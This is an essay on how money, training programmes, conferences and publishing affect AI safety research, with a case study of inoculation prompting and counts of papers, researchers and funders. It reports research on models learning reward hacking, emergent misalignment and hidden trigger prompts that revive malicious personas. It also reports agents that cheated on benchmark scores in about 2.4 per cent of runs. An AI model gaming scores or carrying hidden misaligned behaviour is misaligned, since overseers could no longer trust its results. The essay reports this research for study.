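# How funding, training, conferences and publishing affect progress on AI safety

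## The people, money and venues behind AI safety research

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of their work concerns alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Researchers need money, training, somewhere to publish and access to AI models, and private companies own the most capable models. The field's research system consists of the funders, training programmes, employers, conferences and journals through which researchers do and publish this work.

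Judging such a system requires distinguishing between inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are money, researchers and computing time. Outputs are what researchers make with them, such as papers, datasets and software. Outcomes are changes in the world, in this case AI systems that do less harm. People tend to measure inputs and outputs because they are easy to count, and hope that outcomes improve too. But more funding may not produce more papers, and even if it does, the AI systems people use may be no safer.

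### Safety, ethics and capability research

Three papers show how safety, ethics and capability research differ. In safety research, *Inoculation Prompting* (October 2025), by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, described a way to train a language model on flawed examples without the model picking up the flaw as a general habit. AI ethics research studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of systems in use. The well-known *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial face-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. Capability research makes systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

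Safety research overlaps with other AI research. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper on the same technique as Tan's, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model entirely on cheating solutions to coding problems. With two of their four prompts, the model wrote correct code more often than it had before training. Even a developer with no interest in safety would want that improvement. Sources define safety research differently, so any count of "safety papers" depends on the definition used.

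### From the first grants to government institutes

Before 2015, a few groups worked on the risks of advanced AI, funded by private donations. Open competition for grants began that year. In January, Elon Musk gave $10 million for a grant programme to be run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as law and economics. FLI's press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), called the programme the first of its kind.

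By July, reviewers had gone through almost 300 proposals and recommended 37 teams for a total of about $7 million over three years (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*). That averages about $190,000 per team, or just over $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving and the field's largest philanthropic funder, supplied $1,186,000 of the total. Some grants were very small. AI Impacts, which studies the future course of AI, received $49,310. Together with $8,700 from another institute, that paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016 and a little else (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

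Machine-learning researchers needed specific problems to work on, as well as money. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, helped by setting out five that an ordinary machine-learning group could run experiments on: avoiding harmful side effects, avoiding reward hacking (scoring well by a route the designers did not want), overseeing a system when human feedback is scarce, exploring safely, and coping with situations unlike the training data. Nine years later, Wichers and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning reward hacking and other unwanted behavior.

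Some people in the field doubted that conferences were the right venue for AI safety research. Lightcone Infrastructure builds the AI Alignment Forum, an online hub that opened in October 2018. Its founders wrote, in a passage quoted on the EA Forum, that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or journal, but that a forum offered faster and more comprehensive peer review.

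Major venues have nonetheless accepted safety research. In 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning published a paper by Jan Betley and colleagues on their discovery of "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious on subjects unrelated to code. *Nature* published a version in 2026. The British and US governments announced AI safety institutes in 2023 and have since renamed them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), respectively.

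### Four kinds of employer

Only AI companies can change the training of a real product and measure the effect. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that nearly all its training environments for harmlessness at the time of Claude 4 were plain conversations. Its researchers added descriptions of software tools that were of no use for the request, and misbehaviour fell substantially in tests where the model acts on its own. However, a company is a poor judge of its own product, and it decides which of its findings to publish.

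Universities teach, award degrees and give a few people the security to work on one question for decades. They rarely have the computing power to train a leading model, and they have no inside view of how companies train theirs. For *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) needed to retrain OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with the safety filters off. Several of them hold university posts, but they still needed permission from OpenAI, which granted it through its Researcher Access Program and could have refused.

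Nonprofits can take up a question before it is fashionable, but they depend on repeated fundraising, and a few departures can severely weaken them. The Center on Long-Term Risk asked donors for $400,000 for the coming year in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). In 2025 the Center lost its executive director in January and its research director in August, and it cut back its work on bringing in new people.

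Government institutes can test models and show their findings to the officials who write rules, but the institutes' mandates and budgets depend on politics. A draft American bill would formally authorise CAISI and give it $100 million a year, but it may not pass, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

These categories fit employers better than researchers, who can have more than one affiliation. *Conditional misalignment* lists Daniel Tan under both University College London and the Center on Long-Term Risk. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, lists the paper as a fellow's work, Britain's institute lists it among its research, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says it led the work. Anyone who adds up the outputs these organisations report will count this paper three times.

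### From a grant to an experiment

That paper and a very similar one by Wichers and colleagues make a good case study because the technique went from proposal to use, then ran into problems, all within a year.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on thousands of coding solutions that cheat by returning the answer the test expects without solving the problem. The model learns to cheat. Inoculation prompting keeps the same solutions but changes the training requests, so that each one openly asks for code that passes the given test and fails on other inputs. The developer drops that instruction when the model is in use. Because the model has learnt to cheat when asked, it cheats less without the instruction. Both groups offer the same explanation: the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it as a general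 trait.

AI safety research needs funders, and funders have their own views on what matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which hired Tan out of its summer fellowship, aims to prevent suffering on a vast scale. It studies malicious "personas" in language models because they look especially dangerous given that aim. In this case, the donors' concern led to a problem that companies also had, but that overlap wasn't guaranteed. Funding can also be slow to arrive. Musk's January 2015 gift reached most projects around September. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for a pooled fund, Longview promises to act on urgent opportunities within days, but this is the fundraiser's own claim.

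Nevan Wichers, on a fellowship at Anthropic, ran the experiments in the four main settings, and staff of Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the research centre Constellation advised. *Conditional misalignment* had a similar division of labour. Jan Dubiński, on a fellowship at Constellation, ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the text, Betley proposed the project, and Owain Evans supervised. Junior researchers do most of the work, often on projects that senior researchers choose. The number of good mentors therefore limits how many newcomers a programme can use, however much money it has.

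Research also depends on which models researchers can access. Wichers and colleagues used small models that anyone can download, including Qwen 2 7B and Gemma 2B, and tested only fine-tuning on ready-made examples. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and is rewarded for those that score well, but Wichers and colleagues left that to future work. They also found that the method could be fragile. In one setting, changing the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to a version beginning "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit. Results like these are a reason to try the method on a large model, but they don't show what would happen there.

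Two groups also duplicated some effort by working on the same idea. According to *Inoculation prompting*, the joint announcement of both papers, they learnt of each other too late to merge, so they agreed on a common name and release date. The field did get two independent confirmations of the idea, which is more than most results get.

### How a conference judges a paper

Both groups put their papers online as preprints, before peer review (assessment by other researchers). The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) then accepted Tan's paper for 2026. In most sciences a paper like that goes to a journal, but computer scientists publish mainly through yearly conferences. The usual explanation is that conferences are faster, because the organisers must decide on papers before a fixed date. Researchers' publication records reflect this practice. For example, ML Anthology,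 an index of machine-learning papers, lists four by Tan, three at conferences and one in a journal.

Programme chairs run the selection of papers. Reviewers, who are researchers themselves, each read a few papers and write reports on them. Area chairs work between the two, each overseeing a batch of papers. The *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, list their duties: spotting papers for desk rejection (rejection without full review), finding expert reviewers, chasing them, leading the discussion after the authors have replied, and recommending a decision. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, area chairs make the initial decision with guidance from a senior area chair, according to its *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025). Senior area chairs compare standards across their area chairs and discuss the proposed decisions with the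 programme chairs, according to NeurIPS's *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines* (2025). NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) told area chairs that their judgement on how to weigh the reviews largely determines the programme.

FAccT (2025), a leading conference for AI ethics, suggests thinking of area chairs as acting editors of a journal. Area chairs have similar power but less time. NeurIPS (2026) gave reviewers four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June, and area chairs ten days in July for a first summary judgement. A journal editor who has doubts about a paper can consult another expert, or ask for another experiment and wait for it. An area chair must decide by the deadline, and researchers whose paper is rejected must find another conference or wait a year. This can delay good work by months, and a flawed paper can get through because nobody had time to rerun any experiments.

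Conflict-of-interest rules make it even harder to find reviewers in a small field. NeurIPS hides a submission from reviewers and chairs who have declared the same institution as one of its authors. The rule is right, but many of the people who know the subject best probably can't review a paper with authors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, Constellation and MATS, so the area chair has to find reviewers elsewhere.

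The title of Tan's *Inoculation Prompting* changed between the preprint and the conference version, from "suppress" to "reduce trait expression". The new wording is more modest and, given later results, more accurate. Readers on the forum reviewed Wichers's paper without pay. Several doubted that the odd instructions could be harmless when the training examples contain no cheating. Wichers ran a further test, found that the method damaged the model's ability to follow instructions on one dataset but not on another, and added the result to the paper.

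### From a paper to a product

Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting without waiting for ICLR. According to Dubiński and colleagues, its researchers reported before the end of 2025 that the technique cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in a realistic training set-up, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude. The research reached Anthropic quickly because Wichers and colleagues did it within the company's own fellowship programme, and two Anthropic employees had advised Wichers. A university group with no contacts at a developer might have waited far longer for its work to be used, and other developers remained free to ignore both papers.

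Doubts about inoculation prompting arose after it had been adopted. Early in 2026 Maxime Riché, a co-author of Tan's paper, and a colleague who posts as nielsrolf argued in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* that a model may learn to tie its behaviour to the training prompt, so that results from tests without the prompt look better than they should. In April Dubiński and colleagues tested this. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies under an inoculation prompt, then asked it unrelated questions. When they put the training prompt back, 21.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. In another experiment, with a model trained to take on a Hitler persona, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

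The technique still has some use. It lowered the rate of bad behaviour in ordinary use, and including the model's written reasoning in the training examples cut the effect of the trigger further, from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent in one model. Dubiński and colleagues also did not test the technique in reinforcement learning, where Anthropic uses it. But a developer who ran only the standard tests would have seen no bad behaviour and wrongly recorded the model as free of it.

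The weakness persists in a later version of the method. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a September follow-up that builds the inoculation around an invented word, measured misalignment at 0.21 on questions close to the training material and 0.17 on others. When the prompt included the word "quarantine", the figures rose to 0.51 and 0.37. A tester looking for such triggers in a finished product needs some idea of what the training prompts contained, and for Claude, the people who know this are at Anthropic.

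## How to tell whether safety research is advancing

Inoculation prompting led to two papers, a critique, a test of the critique and a revised method. A count of papers adds one for each, whether it proposes the technique or finds the flaw in it. A headcount adds a few people on fellowships. Neither number measures whether Claude is safer as a result. But researchers have counted papers and people most carefully, and most claims that the field is growing are based on those counts.

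### Counting papers

The most detailed count of conference papers, from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) have accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 subjects and a score for how central safety was to the paper. The instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper are public, so anyone can check its decisions.

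The model labelled 2,328 papers as safety research, or 4.2 per cent.

| Conference year | Safety papers | Safety share of all papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.33% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.71% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.66% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 0.96% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.53% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.15% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.07% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.34% | 11,979 |

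The creators correctly describe this as a 25-fold rise in share, from 0.333 per cent (9 of 2,701 papers) to 8.34 per cent (999 of 11,979). The number of safety papers rose 111-fold, but the conferences were also accepting 4.4 times as many papers overall.

The model found only nine safety papers in 2019, so a few classification decisions greatly change the measured rise. If it had found 12, the rise would be 19-fold, and if it had found six, about 38-fold. Starting in 2020 instead gives a 12-fold rise. The fourfold rise in the share between 2023 and 2025, both years with complete data, is more reliable because it is based on hundreds of papers.

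The share nearly tripled in 2024 alone. Researchers wrote most of that year's papers in the year or so after ChatGPT came out, so chatbots are the obvious explanation. But the count doesn't distinguish people who were new to safety from people who already studied attacks on neural networks and had switched to chatbots.

Four subjects make up 73 per cent of the safety papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, has 657. Alignment training has 457, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause errors) has 298, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) has 286. Some subjects that get a lot of attention in the field barely appear. Control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its overseers, has nine papers. "Model organisms", models that researchers train to have a fault so they can study it, have five. But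 each paper is counted under only one subject, so a paper that builds a faulty model in order to test a training method probably appears under alignment training.

A model that sees only a paper's title and abstract can't check whether the experiments support the abstract, or whether the authors added a sentence about safety because it was in fashion. The boundaries of safety research are also debatable. Interpretability, the largest subject in the count, is included and explainable AI is not, although both try to show why a network gives the answer it does.

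The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. *Conditional misalignment*, the paper that found the hidden triggers, counts only if one of the three conferences accepts it. The count's creators say they measured how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, rather than measuring the whole field.

A looser definition gives far more papers. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), used a trained classifier to search hundreds of millions of articles for those broadly related to AI safety. It found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, compared with 215 in the conference count for 2019 to 2023. ETO's *AI safety*, a later set of tables, lists 11,829 articles with an American author for 2019 to 2024, or 21 per cent of the total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

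How safety research is defined affects its measured growth rate as well as the total. ETO found that annual output roughly quadrupled from 2018 to 2023, while the conference count rose 11-fold in the four years to 2023. Nobody can settle which figure is right because the field has no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it, as ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* points out.

None of these counts measures quality. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database whose creator started with about 350 papers, collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude keep those clearly about safety. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers, and its creator thinks most are not substantive and exist to advance academic careers. The creator was new to the field, so this opinion is weak evidence. *You should go to ML conferences* is more favorable.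 It concedes that the ratio of good work to bad is even worse at conferences than on LessWrong, an online forum, but guesses that conferences have two to three times as much useful safety work in total. Both views are personal impressions, and counting papers can't show which is right.

### Who writes the new papers

The researchers also searched the full texts of the conference papers for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve had one. The number of connected papers rose 30-fold, but their share fell from 56 to 16 per cent because the number of papers without a connection rose from four to 804.

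The search misses some affiliations because it uses a fixed list of organisations and reads only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements. Its creators think it misses about 10 per cent. Correcting for that would make only a small difference, raising the count from 150 to about 167 and the share to 17 per cent. Newer organisations missing from the list could affect the result more. The 2019 figure again depends on nine papers.

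So most of the growth very likely comes from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. Those organisations may still matter as much as before, because outsiders can build on their work without sharing their funding. A student who runs a new experiment on emergent misalignment, for example, builds on the work of the group that discovered it but has no reason to thank that group's funders. The fall doesn't show whether outsiders' papers are better or worse, but it does mean that a funder who wants to change what the field publishes now has to influence many people it doesn't pay.

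Credit for the connected papers depends on the counting rule. Each paper was assigned one lead organisation to avoid counting it several times. By that count, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If every affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Both rankings are accurate, so an organisation could publicise whichever one favours it.

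### Counting people

The best-known headcounts are by Stephen McAleese. His *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that there were about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time workers as one. About 300 did technical research and 100 did non-technical work such as governance and policy. He counted only work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent. He listed organisations, estimated the staff of each from its website, its employees' answers, its publications and LinkedIn, and then added independent researchers.

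When he repeated the exercise in 2025, he got 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 in total. He gave the same figures in a reply to *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*. Taken at face value, the old and new figures imply that the field grew by 40 per cent a year, with technical staff doubling and non-technical staff increasing fivefold.

Some of that growth comes from a more thorough search. The 2022 list had 20 technical organisations. The 2025 list has 70 entries, about 40 of which are organisations and research groups that existed by 2022, though McAleese had counted some of their members under "other" that year. But some of the growth is real, because organisations that he dates to 2023 or later account for about 240 technical FTEs, including 50 at Britain's AI Security Institute. A few of these organisations, such as the model-testing group METR, grew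 out of older ones, so not all 240 were new to the field.

McAleese's fitted curve shows the number of technical staff growing by 21 per cent a year, slower than the 26 per cent implied by a doubling in three years. He assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This makes the curve's early figures too high and its growth rate too low. One reader who was in the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worked on the problem then, while the curve gave about 50.

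Figures for single organisations are rougher still. The 2025 list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs), but a member of the centre put the number at about 18. It gives 25 to Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. Apart Research appeared twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. In 2022 a reader argued that the non-technical total, then 93, should be about 55. The errors run in both directions and will partly cancel, but a difference of 50 people is still too small to tell us much.

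The larger problem is that the lists mostly cover organisations and research groups known for safety work, so they miss a professor who studies jailbreaks in an ordinary computer science department, and anyone who works on safety for part of the week. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, from 2023, put the number working directly on existential risk from AI at 400, with a 90 per cent interval of 200 to 1,000, and the number in complementary roles at another 800. Including the second group triples the total, and more recent estimates that use a broad definition run to a few thousand. McAleese suspects that safety work in universities has grown faster than the organisations he counts. The 804 unconnected conference papers suggest that he is right, since they outnumber the technical staff on his list.

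Safety research can also grow and still fall behind AI development. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and most of them do not work on safety.

Would twice as many researchers make twice as much progress? McAleese approached this with Lotka's law, a formula for how unevenly researchers publish. The number of people Y who publish X items is

Y = C / Xⁿ

where C is the number who publish exactly one. For six months of posts on the AI Alignment Forum he used C = 80 and n = 2.3. That gives 80 people with one post, about 16 with two and about six with three. C multiplies every term, so doubling C doubles the total number of posts. This is an assumption, though, and McAleese did not test it: the formula takes for granted that newcomers will be as productive as the people already there. A commenter preferred Price's law, under which the square root of the number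 of contributors produces half the work. That would be 20 people out of 400 and 33 out of 1,100. On this view, 700 extra people add 13 to the group that does half the work.

McAleese also noted that more posts do not necessarily mean faster progress. Extra people help most when a problem splits into parts that they can work on separately.

### Changes in AI systems

Better evidence of progress comes from the systems themselves. One sign is that developers adopt a method, which takes more time and money than citing it. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, calls RLHF today's primary alignment technique. Its founders also say that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet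 changed how developers train the largest models.

Adoption is still an imperfect test. Companies adopt methods that are cheap or that improve the product, and RLHF makes chatbots more pleasant to use. A method in use can also have a serious flaw, as Anthropic's early use of inoculation prompting showed.

Another sign is that researchers find and fix failures before release. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published by Anthropic, describes AI agents that do alignment research. The agents mitigated ten alignment failures with about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than published training methods use. The paper cautions that this result covers only those ten failures and isn't direct evidence about alignment overall. It also gives good reason to distrust scores, because about 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 runs involved cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope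 of a luckier score, and some built training data that imitated the benchmark. The researchers caught and excluded these runs because they were monitoring the agents. Human researchers under pressure to publish face the same temptations, usually without anyone monitoring them. Scores can also mislead because some safety benchmarks improve simply when a model becomes more capable.

To judge progress from failures, you need to know how many were caught before release, how many got through, and how much the product was used. The number caught can rise simply because there are more failures to catch. Suppose a developer catches 40 failures one year and users discover another 10, and the next year it catches 60 and users discover 30. It caught 50 per cent more failures in the second year, but its share of all known failures fell from 80 to 67 per cent. If three times as many people used the product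 that year, however, the number of failures discovered per user stayed the same. Even these three figures leave out failures that nobody has noticed.

Some research can't yet be judged by counting failures in a product. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other science. If a theory is about systems much more capable than today's, there is no product to test it on yet, and by the time there is, it may be too late to use the result.

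### What researchers say about progress

The founders of Sequent set out to solve this problem. They came from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies mathematical learning theory to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the group. Pfau, another founder, posted the launch announcement on 10 June 2026. It attracted attention for the heading "Alignment is not on track", but the text beneath is more cautious, saying that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years and that it is "unclear whether alignment is on track" to be ready by then.

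Resolution's founders think the AI companies' methods work but are "essentially reactive", meaning they come without an explanation of when they will fail. Inoculation prompting, with its hidden triggers, fits this description well. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in training and testing will also behave well in situations nobody can control.

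Such a reason might come from a better theory of how networks learn, or from an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that, with enough training time and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level. These guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution therefore plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions, then make actual training match those assumptions as closely as it can. Its founders say that every one of their approaches could fail. They would also regard solid evidence that alignment is hard as a useful result.

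An organisation that is asking for money has a reason to say that things are going badly. Resolution's founders hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that they received $108 million after a six-week process, with $52 million more depending on hiring and computing needs. The grant shows that the largest funder found their case persuasive, but it is an input and not yet evidence about whether alignment is going any better. It will also make future headcounts harder to interpret, because Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and some of them were already on McAleese's list at Timaeus or the AI Security Institute. The founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere.

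Jack Clark was less worried about the present in *Import AI 461*, though as a co-founder of Anthropic he also has an interest. He called today's systems "somewhat aligned" and thought their surprising failures were roughly acceptable because companies have learnt to monitor and work on such failures. But he agreed that much better techniques are needed before AI systems start to build their own successors. More optimistic people in the field argue that today's models are already well aligned and can help to monitor the next generation.

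These people disagree mainly over whether good behaviour in today's models is evidence that far more capable systems will behave well. Optimists expect good behaviour to carry over from one generation of models to the next, with each generation helping to check its successor. Sequent's founders want a reason to believe that before relying on it. We can't infer how many researchers hold each view from statements by a few prominent people. Asking researchers only whether alignment is "on track" wouldn't help much either, because someone could sensibly answer yes for today's chatbots and no for superintelligence.

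### Checking a claim of growth

- Find the definition, and look for what it leaves out as well as what it includes.
- Look up the number in the first year. If it is tiny, recalculate from a later year.
- Compare with the growth of AI research as a whole over the same period.
- Check whether the later count used a longer list or a more thorough search.
- For people, ask how many are new to the field and how many changed employer.
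- For money, ask how much has been paid and how much is conditional.
- For a method, look for a test by people who did not invent it, under conditions its inventors did not choose.
- For failures, get the number caught, the number that reached users, and how much people used the system.

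## How the amount and source of money steer the research

Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024. Money on that scale affects how many people the field can employ, what they study, how long they can stay on one problem, and how many research groups would be in trouble if a single donor changed its plans.

### Who pays in 2026

Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Fieldbuilding includes training and events. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in the whole of 2025. These commitments are often spread over several years, so researchers will receive less than $1 billion in 2026 itself.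 Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Late in 2025, Forbes India's *Change agents* put his fortune at $11 billion and their foundation's assets at about another $10 billion.

The other philanthropic funders are much smaller, and their figures are harder to compare. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. According to its website, its all-time total for reducing AI risk rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. That is an increase of $177 million in half a year, but doubling it would only give a guess at the annual figure. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, but it also supports other causes, such as animal welfare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer at Skype. Shapira (2026), who helped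 choose the grants in SFF's 2026 round, put the round at $20 million to $40 million in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*

Individuals and very small projects have usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 and has historically given about $6 million a year. In 2026 it warned of delays while it looked for new leadership. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, is launching a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team.

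The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about 26 per cent of OpenAI, could become a very large funder. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), and it has pledged $25 billion in the longer run. But that money covers far more than safety, so it is hard to infer from these totals how much safety researchers will get. The Foundation's first $100 million of grants in the life sciences went to research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. Zaremba runs the Foundation's "AI resilience" programme, which also covers biological threats and young people's use of AI. Through this programme, the Foundation plans to fund independent testing, industry standards and foundational research on safer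 models.

The same caution applies to other general foundations. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for AI, biotechnology and quantum computing together. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, started a $10 million programme for foundational safety research but also funds work that makes AI more capable.

Government programmes contain a good deal of private money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has £27 million for about 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists backers including two British public bodies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), as well as Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. In the United States,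 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. Adding these programmes to the private funders' totals therefore counts some money twice.

AI companies mainly pay for safety research by employing the researchers. A rough way to estimate the cost is to multiply the size of a safety team by twice the average salary, which allows for computing, offices and other expenses. For 2023, this gave about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million) for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture combined. The teams have grown since, so the figure now mainly illustrates the method. Some companies also give outsiders computing time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for its own service, Tinker.

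### How much research does more money buy?

McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. If they shared $1 billion equally over three years, each would get about $300,000 a year, which could plausibly pay for a researcher and some computing time. But many of the people on his list work for AI companies or governments and don't need money from Coefficient Giving. So the $1 billion can be well spent only if the field grows quickly or each researcher starts to use much more computing power.

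One way to check a grant is to compare the growth in a group's funding with the growth in its staff and finished projects. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, $68 million for three years, more than double the support of the previous four years. Annual support therefore rose at least 2.7-fold, from at most $8.5 million to about $22.7 million. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity. If it does, its capacity will have grown about as much as its funding, as one would hope. It would be a warning sign if a group's budget tripled while its staff and finished projects barely increased.

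A shortage of money can keep willing people out of AI safety research. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes talented people in Beijing who would like to work on AI safety full-time but have almost nowhere to do it. It identifies money as the main obstacle, more than lack of concern. China has 539 billionaires, but its charity law requires private giving to follow the Communist Party's leadership, which makes independent organisations hard to fund. This leaves much of the work to the state, universities and companies that sell safety as a service.

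A sudden increase in funding can also do damage. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that newly rich employees of AI companies will want to spend on American AI policy but find only a handful of advocacy groups able to take large sums. Those groups have reason to protect their position, and heavy spending through a few of them may provoke a backlash. Research groups are less at risk of a backlash from voters, but a donor who wants to spend quickly on research is also tempted to give more to the few organisations that already know how to apply.

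### Dependence on one funder

The 2026 count of conference papers also recorded which funders the authors thanked. Among safety papers, 120 credited Open Philanthropy, 10 the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy therefore received 87 per cent of these 138 credits.

However, credits don't measure how much money a funder gave, because authors thank it once whether it gave them $5,000 or $5 million. Company researchers rarely thank their employer for their salary, and money for an office or a training programme may never appear in a paper. Coefficient Giving recently decided to give Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years, yet AI control, the subject Redwood is best known for, accounts for only nine papers in the count. Funders also fund each other. About 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.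 If the same share of the fund's ten credits is attributed to Open Philanthropy, the 87 per cent rises to 90.

A rough comparison in dollars gives a lower figure. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is 76 per cent of the combined total when added to Longview's $177 million for the first half of 2026, Macroscopic's $100 million and SFF's $40 million. If Longview keeps up its pace until December, the share falls to 67 per cent, which would still make Coefficient Giving the dominant funder. Neither percentage is very reliable, because the sums mix commitments, plans and slightly different causes, and leave out the OpenAI Foundation.

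The field as a whole doesn't depend on one donor, although Open Philanthropy dominates its philanthropic funding. Only 120 of 2,328 safety papers, about 5 per cent, credit Open Philanthropy. Dedicated nonprofits depend most on a single donor. Redwood's new grant is worth at least $35 million a year, and SFF would have to spend nearly all of a typical round to replace it. If no other funder could afford to take over, an organisation's researchers have a strong reason to avoid offending the one they have.

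Having several funders does little to protect a research group if one of them provides most of the money. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI named five principal supporters and argued that diverse funding would protect its independence and help it through bad years. That is a good reason to seek several funders, but the announcement gives only the total, not how much each gave. Five contributions of $6 million would offer real protection, while one of $26 million and four of $1 million would offer very little.

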